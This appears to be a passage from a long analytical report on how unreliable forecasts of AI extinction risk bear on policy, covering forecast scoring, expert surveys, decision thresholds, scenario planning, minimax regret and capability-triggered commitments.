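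The two groups gave almost the same forecasts as each other for both 2047 and 2097, so the specialists' record also gives no help in choosing between them for those dates. But each group's answers can be checked for consistency. If the yearly risk is constant, an 11% chance in 25 years implies a chance of 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%, in 100 years, close to the 40% that the specialists gave. The others' 18% implies 55%, well above the 42% they gave. Group averages need not follow this formula exactly, and people may have expected the danger to fall. But most participants in the study raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened, and the proliferation specialists made this error least. Consistency can be checked on the day someone makes a forecast, although a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

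### Telling 1% from one in a million

Overestimating the chance of disaster is also hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. They argue that even if the first had the better record on everyday questions, that would not show whose estimate to trust. The first forecaster might be slightly more accurate about common events but overestimate the chance of very rare ones by a factor of thousands.

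Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. The two judge different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

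To see where the number comes from, start with the gap between the two forecasters. They differ only on events with a true probability p below 1%, where G's expected logarithmic penalty is higher by

p ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.99).

The gap averages about 0.0025 for p between 0% and 1%. Only one event in 100 is that unlikely, so the average gap over all events is 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025.

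Luck is much larger than this. The penalty on a single event has a variance of 0.25, and since F and G judge different events, their luck is independent. After N forecasts each, the difference between their average penalties has a variance of 0.5 / N. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, the gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is 1 / 0.01⁴, a rough estimate that leaves out the constants. Under their assumptions, the true number is about 20 times higher.

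But the result depends heavily on giving the two forecasters different events. Narayanan and Kapoor did not work out what happens when both judge the same ones, so the figures that follow are not theirs. On 99% of shared events, F and G give identical probabilities and get identical scores, so luck on those events cancels out. The gap is still 0.000025, but the variance of the difference on each event falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025. The number needed is now

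N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000.

If the organisers also choose only events with true probabilities below 1%, F and G differ on every question. The gap and the variance both rise to about 0.0025, and the number of questions needed falls to 1.645² / 0.0025, or about 1,080.

| Events the two forecasters judge | Forecasts each must make |
|---|---|
| Different events, with chances from 0% to 100% | 2.2 billion |
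| The same events, with chances from 0% to 100% | 108,000 |
| The same events, all with chances below 1% | 1,080 |

The last two figures are somewhat too low because they assume that the difference in scores follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when about five of the rare events happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000 and 1,400. The choice of scoring rule also matters much less when the events are shared. With the Brier rule, the bell-curve estimate for the second row is about 80,000, compared with around two trillion when the events are different.

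Larger errors are easier to find. If 300 unrelated events each had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, almost certainly none of them would happen. But a forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance would have implied a 95% chance of at least one happening. Organisers could run such a test by asking forecasters how likely each of several hundred small banks, or several hundred dams, is to fail this year. They would have to avoid events with a common cause, since one financial crash could bring down many of the banks.

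So a well-designed tournament can detect people who exaggerate rare risks, and having everyone answer the same questions, as is usual, already helps a lot. This method can't test forecasts of extinction, because there are no 1,000 separate extinctions to ask about. A tournament on banks and dams could show that someone does not inflate small probabilities in general. We would still have to judge whether the same person inflates the risk from AI, for the same reason that a good record on elections is little evidence of accuracy about aliens.

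Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that logarithmic scoring pushes estimates up, because the penalty is infinite if an event given zero probability happens, so an unsure forecaster will want to stay well above zero. This objection seems weaker. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 5%. Both the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule, which has no infinite penalty, reward them for reporting the average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the median, one in a million, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief, but an official weighing costs and benefits needs the average.

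### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two separate groups, and paying each person for how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look hard for the truth, each person can best match its median by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people settle on because they expect others to settle on it.

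Forecasters who are rewarded only for agreeing can settle on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once they expect to agree on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs. But if everybody knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and believes that serious work leads to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

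The researchers tested the method in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned people to three groups. One group was scored on how well it predicted other forecasters' answers, another was scored in the normal way on how the questions resolved, and the third received neither score. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. In the second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates converged on a ranking of the policies, and the researchers say that ranking holds up well in hindsight.

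The second study also dealt with the problem that makes forecasts about an AI pause misleading. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so the researchers asked what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same at first.

The evidence is encouraging for questions of this kind. The first study is stronger because it compared the forecasts with real outcomes, but researchers could check the answers to its questions, and effort could help people find them. Epidemiologists also knew a good deal about how respiratory viruses spread. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method works in such settings but doubt that it works for extinction from AI, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

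The clearest difficulty is mistakes that everyone shares. If the true risk is 4% and both groups believe it is 0.4%, everyone predicts 0.4% and collects the full prize. Karger and colleagues reply that good forecasters are well calibrated on many subjects, so nobody would gain by assuming that the others are biased. That is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but superforecasters all earned their records on short-range questions. If they learned from those questions to expect too little change, they will all make the same error and still predict each other's answers very well.

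New evidence can also fail to reach the forecasts. Imagine someone whose research has persuaded them that a risk is 3%, when most people say 0.38%. They think there is a 20% chance that the other group will find the same evidence and move to 3%, and an 80% chance that it will stay where it is. With a penalty based on squared distance, their best answer is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.38% = 0.9%,

less than a third of what they believe. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an important article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This works for facts that someone can look up. It does not help if all 50 start from the same mistaken assumption, because their chances of noticing it are not independent.

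The XPT reduced the pressure to conform by asking participants for their own forecasts and for their predictions of other people's. A participant who thought the others were wrong about 2100 could say so and still earn money by predicting their forecasts correctly. But the participant's own estimate for 2100, which is the figure officials want, earned no direct reward for accuracy.

Publishing the results makes the next tournament harder to run. Anyone who enters a repeat of the XPT can look up both groups' medians for extinction from AI, and could easily predict what other people will say by copying those figures with a small adjustment for recent news. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that estimates could then converge from one tournament to the next without anyone learning anything new about the risk.

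## What do unreliable forecasts do to the choice of strategy?

Governments and funders have to decide what to do about AI even though nobody can show whose forecast for 2100 deserves trust. Luke Muehlhauser faced this problem as head of AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, which had made grants in this area since about 2015. The foundation wanted to make more, but he struggled to find enough projects that seemed likely to do good.

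### Which goals help and which harm

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that he found it hard to choose between intermediate goals because it was difficult to know which of them would clearly improve the outcome. These goals are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a single project. One example is licensing the developers of the largest AI models. An equivalent in global health is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine.

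In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that the field lacked strategic clarity, meaning that people did not know well enough which intermediate goals help, and which harm, to commit resources to them. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people who, like him, cared most about AI's effects on the very long-term future. They agreed on very little. They disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm, whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, and how a catastrophe would probably come about. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

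A charity that doesn't know whether a vaccine will save 100 lives or 1,000 can still be confident that buying it is better than doing nothing. Muehlhauser's uncertainty was worse because it was about whether the effect would be good or bad. Many AI policies change how fast the technology advances, so people who disagree about whether speed is dangerous will also disagree about whether those policies help.

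In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) writes that in 2022 he weakly favoured US subsidies for making computer chips. A year later he weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind back.

Strategic clarity is possible even when experts disagree. Open Philanthropy could have backed a goal that other experts opposed if it had good enough reasons. But Muehlhauser took the disagreement as a sign that nobody had such reasons, because the open questions were fundamental and hard to settle with evidence.

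One reader objected that hardly anyone had tried to settle these questions, and had found it easy to identify useful goals, such as making sure that the people in charge are well prepared for important decisions about AI. Muehlhauser replied that there was a fair amount of unpublished work, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the reader's goal had critics, though some of them thought it would make little difference rather than do harm.

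### The 2022 survey of intermediate goals

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to run a survey on the subject, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it thought knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes.

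When MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey, they put the results in an online folder and asked readers to request access. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks of sharing had changed. Readers must still follow a policy on what they pass on, so an official who wants to cite the level of support for a licensing law has to check it first.

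Convergence Analysis summarises the five theories of victory into which the survey's report sorted people's plans:

- An international body monitors AI development and stops unsafe projects.
- The United States, probably with its allies, uses its influence to stop them.
- The leading companies give safety a higher priority and coordinate with one another.
- One company builds a minimal AGI that is aligned and uses it to end the period of greatest danger.
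- Humanity muddles through with many different methods and adaptable institutions.

People who hold different theories can take opposite sides on the same policy. Denying China advanced chips may strengthen the United States, which helps if stopping unsafe projects depends on American influence, but it may also make China less willing to join an international body. Someone who expects one careful company to build the first AGI will want to help that company stay ahead, while someone who hopes that companies will coordinate may worry that such help would speed up the race. They could agree on the risk of catastrophe and still want to fund different goals.

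The survey's timing also limits its usefulness. In a discussion of the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of its authors warned that it predates ChatGPT, after which governments became open to policies that had seemed infeasible, so the list of 53 goals may have some odd gaps.

### Has agreement grown?

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was somewhat clearer about what he wanted. He wrote that much had changed in two years and named 12 US policies that he tentatively expected to lower the risk. They included a licence for developing the most capable models, independent safety tests, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. But he warned that any of the 12 could do more harm than good, and that many experts supported each one and many opposed it.

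The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the opponents, could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, but he thought security features built into chips would amount to complete surveillance of people's computers and drive activity underground. He also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals.

In the same year, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported much wider agreement about what AI companies should do in *New Survey*. They asked 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. A majority supported 49 of them. Several practices, including checks for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, had 98% agreement. The practice with the most opposition, at 16.2%, was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which is also the one most closely related to how fast AI should advance.

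The experts could agree without choosing between practices or saying what they would give up for them. They also said what companies should do, not what the law should require. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research into AI's reliability and security is even weaker evidence. In it, 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one area of research as both important and tractable, which encouraged its organisers, but if the list had enough areas, each of the 52 could have chosen a different one.

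Even people known for opposite forecasts can agree on policy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and one of their co-authors on *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Narayanan and Kapoor. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides still wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the developers' systems, whistleblowers to have more legal protection, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that it would be dangerous for a company to achieve very rapid progress in secret.

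None of these measures would limit how fast companies may develop AI, and agreement on such limits does not seem to have grown in the same way. In 2026 employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" the most advanced work. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find it unclear how severe the risks from automated AI research would be, but still think the possible harm justifies some preparation. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, is more doubtful. He finds near-term policy confusing apart from two recommendations, because some proposals stop looking good once he traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

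### Katzke's argument

Katzke, who wrote the Convergence Analysis article, blames the lack of strategic clarity on poor forecasts. His argument has five steps:

1. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording, so neither a single expert nor the average is a reliable guide.
2. Practised forecasters do little better, because many questions about AI have no clear reference class and their record on AI is worse than on other subjects.
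3. Putting the two groups together did not solve the problem, since they stayed far apart after months of debate in the XPT.
4. Reliable forecasts about AI are therefore unavailable.
5. As a result, people working on AI governance lack the clarity to choose between intermediate goals.

He concludes that they should also compare how strategies perform across several possible futures, a method called scenario planning.

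The evidence for the early steps is good, although some of Metaculus's scores on AI are better than Katzke's summary suggests. The last step is harder to accept, because it holds only if better forecasts would make the strategy clear.

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 3%, officials would still not know what to do. As a critic of one survey on AI risk pointed out, a low chance of a good outcome could be a reason to shut down AI research or to put more money into it. The right choice depends on what each policy would change. Katzke could fairly reply that predicting a policy's effects is also forecasting, so the difficulty of choosing is part of the problem he describes.

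He could not say the same about values. A policy that cut the risk from 3% to 2.7% would prevent about 24 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Someone who also counts everybody who might be born over the next million years would give up far more to achieve that reduction than someone who counts only people alive today, even if the two agree on every forecast.

Politics can also make it hard to choose a strategy. Muehlhauser thought the world needed global rules on AI, but he had not seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. That judgement is partly a forecast and partly about bargaining, which changes what is feasible. He guessed that the United States should adopt a policy first and then persuade other countries to follow, as it had done with its controls on chip exports.

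### When the disputed number matters

The last step of Katzke's argument also fails in the other direction, because people can sometimes choose well with very poor forecasts. For example, a policy might remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. An official can compare its downsides with its benefit by expressing the downsides as an amount of risk. If they amount to 0.1 percentage points, then the money spent, lost freedom and delayed inventions are together as bad as an extra 0.1-point chance of extinction. That conversion is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it.

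If r is the risk, f the fraction that the policy removes and c the cost, the policy is worthwhile when

f × r > c, or r > c / f.

If f is a tenth and c is 0.1 points, the policy is worth adopting only if the risk is above 1%. In the XPT, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the experts should support the policy and the superforecasters should oppose it. If c is only 0.01 points, the threshold falls to 0.1% and both groups should support the policy.

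| Risk of extinction by 2100 | Risk removed | Net benefit if the cost is 0.1 points | Net benefit if the cost is 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points | 0.29 points |
| 0.38% | 0.038 points | −0.062 points | 0.028 points |

At the lower cost, the official no longer has to decide which of the two medians, 0.38% or 3%, is right. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would still object, since that is far below 0.1%.

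Even at the higher cost, the official doesn't need an exact figure, only a view on whether the risk is above 1%. Suppose they give the experts' figure a weight of w and the superforecasters' figure the rest. The average risk is above 1% when

w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38% > 1%,

which is true for any w above about 24%. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts (a weight of 25%) should still just support the policy.

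This calculation assumes that the policy certainly removes a tenth of the risk. Muehlhauser's main difficulty was that he often could not be sure that a policy would reduce the risk at all. If there is a 60% chance that it removes a tenth and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth, the expected reduction is

0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10% = 2%

of whatever the risk is. The threshold for the expensive policy rises from 1% to 5%, so neither group should support it. For the cheap policy it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which puts the two groups on opposite sides again. Doubts about what a policy does can therefore reopen a disagreement that a low cost had made irrelevant.

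Estimates of how much a policy would reduce the risk can matter more than the disagreement about the risk itself. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% but thinks the expensive policy would halve it expects a reduction of 0.19 percentage points, and should support the policy. An expert who puts the risk at 3% but thinks the policy would remove only a hundredth of it expects a reduction of 0.03 percentage points, and should not. They disagree about the policy because they differ on how well it would work, so a debate about the probability of extinction would not address their disagreement.

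Some policies have enough other benefits to be worthwhile even if AI poses no extinction risk. For example, if companies have to report serious AI incidents, regulators can learn from cases of fraud or faulty medical software, much as aviation regulators learn from near misses. If those benefits are large enough, they justify the rule on their own. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which they describe as compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible.

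A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test. Encouraging businesses to adopt AI quickly might do a lot of good if the risk is tiny, but could make matters worse if it is 20%. A reporting rule would probably help in both cases, but at 20% it might be far from enough.

### Can a government act on a guess?

The case for expensive policies still depends on the disputed number, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on it. Unlike a person betting on a horse race, a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

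Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open AI models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The companies and researchers who benefit from such models would bear most of the burden. If they ask why the restriction is needed, a minister can point to the median forecast from a forecasting tournament, but not to a reference class or a theory that supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the number only makes the case look more scientific than it is.

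Campaigners cite forecasts to support their proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes strict limits on AI development. In support, it cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe, a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The survey figure is a fair choice, since it is the lowest of the four that AI Impacts got by wording the question differently. But none of the figures comes with reasoning that a citizen could check.

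The Metaculus product manager who answered Narayanan and Kapoor thinks leaving out numbers would make things worse, because nobody can hold an official to a word like "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the product manager asks by how much. With a figure, readers could compare that claim with the opposite one and see which assumptions it depends on.

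Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, and conclude that most people cannot interpret such numbers. But the episode can also support giving numbers, because if Khan had just said that she was optimistic, her audience would not have known how worried she was.

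The two sides are closer on what forecasters should publish. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want them to stop, but they want every forecast to come with an explanation of its process and evidence, and they praise the XPT for doing this. A threshold is also easier to explain to the public than a forecast. A minister could say that a law is worth passing if the risk is above 1%, and publish the assumptions behind that figure. Citizens who think the risk is lower would then know what they are disputing. This would make the decision more open, but it would not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because those citizens might still reject the law.

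Voters might also approve a restriction without agreeing on a probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In another US survey, 59% agreed with the same statement and 26% disagreed, most often because they thought other problems were more important. Neither result shows how much people would give up to reduce the risk. Majority support is also a weaker test than the one Narayanan and Kapoor propose, since the 26% who disagreed may include many reasonable people.

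### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish the size of the risk, the decision may depend on which side has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. They examine why forecasts might be too high and set aside why they might be too low, because advocates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. If people started to use low estimates to demand restrictions, they say, those estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

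This rule protects people from restrictions based on imagined disasters. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost anything, including a complete halt to AI development. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. A government that accepted the 1% without evidence could impose enormous burdens for very little benefit, and it would have no principled way to reject the next frightening guess.

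Those who would put the burden of proof on developers can point out that doing nothing is also a choice that harms people. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a new medicine is safe before they may sell it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants judged that AI's risks fall broadly on users and the public, while the main responsibility for addressing those risks lies with leading developers and those who govern them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful.

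Advocates of regulation can use the same study to make a case that does not rely on extinction. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10%. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, though shared causes would make it lower. These forecasts are also guesses, but they can be checked soon. The experts will lose credibility if no such catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, and sceptics will have less reason to demand further proof if several do.

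Uncertainty also weakens confident reassurance about AI risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay agreed that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how they could then be sure that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no better reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they don't need that forecast, because in their view restrictions are unjustified until someone makes the case for them, whether or not they would backfire.

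Such a rule can block a policy that looks worthwhile, such as the expensive one in the earlier example. An official who gives the experts' 3% a weight of 30% puts the average risk at about 1.17%, just above the threshold, so the policy looks worthwhile. But if the case for restriction must be more likely right than wrong, the weight has to be above 50%, and the official would have to reject the policy. Someone might accept losing the policy to protect people from restrictions they never had good reason to accept, but someone who thinks developers are imposing the risk without consent would not.

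How strict the rule should be may also depend on a policy's stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is less important for forecasts to satisfy every reasonable person when they are used for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. By that standard, a government could require companies to report AI incidents based on weaker evidence than it would need to ban open models.

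## How can policy be made when forecasts are weak?

A government that cannot tell whether the risk from AI is 0.4% or 3% can look for policies that make sense at either figure. It can compare policies across several futures, put off the decisions that are hardest to reverse, or write rules that apply only once AI reaches a measured level. These approaches depend less on forecasts than a plan built on a single prediction does, but they still need some.

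### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis recommends as a complement to forecasting, starts with the uncertain features of the world that matter most to a decision. Planners call these strategic parameters, and they include when AGI will arrive and how hard it will be to align. What counts as an uncertainty depends on who is planning. A small charity has to guess whether there will be international safety standards, while the US government can help create them.

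A scenario combines one value from each parameter. The economist Anton Korinek has considered three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic has considered three levels of difficulty for AI safety, which it calls optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Combining the timelines with the difficulty levels gives nine scenarios.

Planners combine parameters such as AGI timelines and alignment difficulty because the implications of one can depend on the other. Someone might generally prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but want the benefits sooner if alignment turns out to be easy.

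The number of combinations grows quickly. Hua and Belfield studied how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They used four parameters with three values each, such as the speed of development and the number of leading developers, and one with six values, which described whether the developers were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. That makes

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486

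scenarios. Nobody could reason carefully through all of them, so Hua and Belfield mostly assessed one parameter at a time. This reduced the work to 18 values, but it also lost most of the information about how parameters interact.

Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which gives 15,116,544 scenarios. That is too many to study one by one, so they asked experts to forecast each parameter, then used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. The method was meant to make up for weak forecasts, but it still relied on them to choose the scenarios. As Convergence Analysis points out, the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts.

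Even with the small grid, policymakers need probabilities when no strategy works in every scenario. Suppose a treaty would take ten years to negotiate, so it helps only in the six scenarios without AGI in five years, and an emergency plan helps only in the other three. The treaty helps in twice as many scenarios, but counting them this way assumes they are all equally likely. If there is a 70% chance of AGI in five years, the emergency plan is more than twice as likely to be useful.

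Convergence Analysis accepts that planners must judge which scenarios are more likely, and suggests using the grid to find out what to forecast. If the treaty and the emergency plan would do equal good when they work, planners only have to know whether AGI is more likely than not to arrive within five years. Answering that is still hard, but much easier than giving a probability for every scenario.

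### Choosing the policy with the least regret

Some researchers look for policies that do reasonably well whatever happens. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), for example, calls for governance that stays robust across divergent technological futures. Minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, is one way to make "robust" precise. For each future, the planner finds the policy that would turn out best and calculates how much worse each of the others would do, which is called that policy's regret. The planner then chooses the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest.

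The table gives invented scores for three policies in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 (0) | 20 (0) | −60 (60) | 60 |
| Build the capacity to regulate | 8 (2) | 18 (2) | −20 (20) | 20 |
| Strict limits now | 2 (8) | −10 (30) | 0 (0) | 30 |

Minimax regret favours building capacity, and the planner does not need any probabilities to reach that answer. To compare expected values, the planner does need them. If the three futures have chances of 60%, 37% and 3%, having no new rules scores

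0.6 × 10 + 0.37 × 20 − 0.03 × 60 = 11.6,

while building capacity scores 10.9 and strict limits score −2.5. The planner should then do nothing. Building capacity costs 2 points in either of the safer futures and saves 40 in the dangerous one, so its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing once the chance of danger exceeds 2/42, or 4.8%.

The policy that minimax regret selects depends on which futures the planner lists, even though the method seems to avoid the argument over whether the risk is above or below 4.8%. Without the dangerous future, it selects no new rules, which is the best policy in both of the others. If the planner instead keeps the dangerous future and adds a fourth, in which danger arrives too suddenly for even a well-prepared regulator to respond, the scores there might be −100 for no new rules, −80 for building capacity and 0 for strict limits. The largest regrets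 for the three policies would then be 100, 80 and 30, so minimax regret would select strict limits.

The planner would get this result even if the sudden danger had only a one-in-a-million chance, which would change the expected values by only about 0.0001 points. To keep far-fetched futures from determining the result, the planner has to leave them out, which requires judging how unlikely a future must be before it can be ignored.

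The scores are forecasts too. The −20 for building capacity is based on the assumption that a prepared government would prevent two-thirds of the harm. An official who doesn't know whether a policy would help or hurt, as Muehlhauser often did not, can't fill in the table with any confidence. The exercise is still useful because it shows which assumption determines the result. In this example, people who favour building capacity and people who favour strict limits should be discussing how likely danger is to arrive without warning.

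### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should mostly avoid restricting AI for now but prepare to regulate it well. Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
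- Governments will need years to build the institutions for this.

Many of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would give governments better information. They want developers to report safety test results and security measures to a government agency, and independent auditors to check that companies follow their own safety plans. They think the burden would be small. Under a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. They also want legal protection for more whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks.

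Governments also need people who can understand the information. Winter and Bullock recommend more money and a wider role for the US government's AI testing centre, which has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. They suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also want better protection against the theft of AI models, because a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign rival has already copied.

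The strategy is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that the stakes justify even a 95% chance of wasting the money. For example, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, which is tiny compared with the effects of an industrial revolution. But this calculation works only if failure does no harm beyond wasting the money. If the programme also had a 5% chance of doing equally large harm, the expected harm would cancel out the expected benefit, leaving only the cost. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should be wary of measures that could backfire.

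They also acknowledge that their strategy rests on predictions. It requires a real chance that AI will transform society within a decade, but not a specific date for AGI. Someone who thinks this chance is negligible has little reason to support the spending.

A harder objection is that waiting can also remove options. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Limits on AI development could also come too late. For example, a law can't remove every copy of a powerful model once a company has released it for anyone to download.

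Suppose limits on AI development cost 5 points whenever a government imposes them, and there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cost 100 points unless limits are in place in time. Imposing them now costs 5 points for certain. If the government waits, it pays nothing when AI is safe. When AI is dangerous, it pays 5 points if it gets a warning in time and 100 if it does not. If q is the chance that the warning comes too late, the expected cost of waiting is

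0.1 × [(1 − q) × 5 + q × 100].

This is less than 5 as long as q is below about 47%. If the chance that AI is dangerous is 30%, waiting is better only if q is below 12%. So a government that waits still needs to estimate the danger roughly and forecast whether it would notice the danger in time. Better testing and reporting should lower q, so people who want strict limits have a good reason to support those measures too.

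Winter and Bullock reply that regulation is also hard to undo. They cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. They also doubt that limits in democracies would reduce the risk, because research would continue in authoritarian countries. And they think a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon. These are forecasts about politics, and an advocate of limits could dispute any of them.

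Governments might also misuse the capacity they build. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They point to a recent dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to be abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Most of their measures would be harder to abuse, but anyone deciding how much power to give a regulator still has to predict how future governments will use it.

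### Rules triggered by what AI can do

Winter and Bullock also support if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. A company might promise to strengthen its security if a test shows that its model could help people make biological weapons. The company and its critics can agree to this without agreeing on when, or whether, such a model will arrive.

Policymakers still have to agree on a capability threshold that leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs nine months to build safeguards. A model could pass the threshold just after a test, so the safeguards might not be ready for 15 months. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that AI will take at least 15 months to get from there to the dangerous level. Setting it requires a forecast of AI progress, though over a much shorter period than a forecast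 for 2100. Forecasters have a better record over such periods, but they have often underestimated AI's scores on tests, so the company should leave a margin.

Anthropic applied a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But it could not rule it out, as it had been able to with earlier models, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They included filters to block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model.

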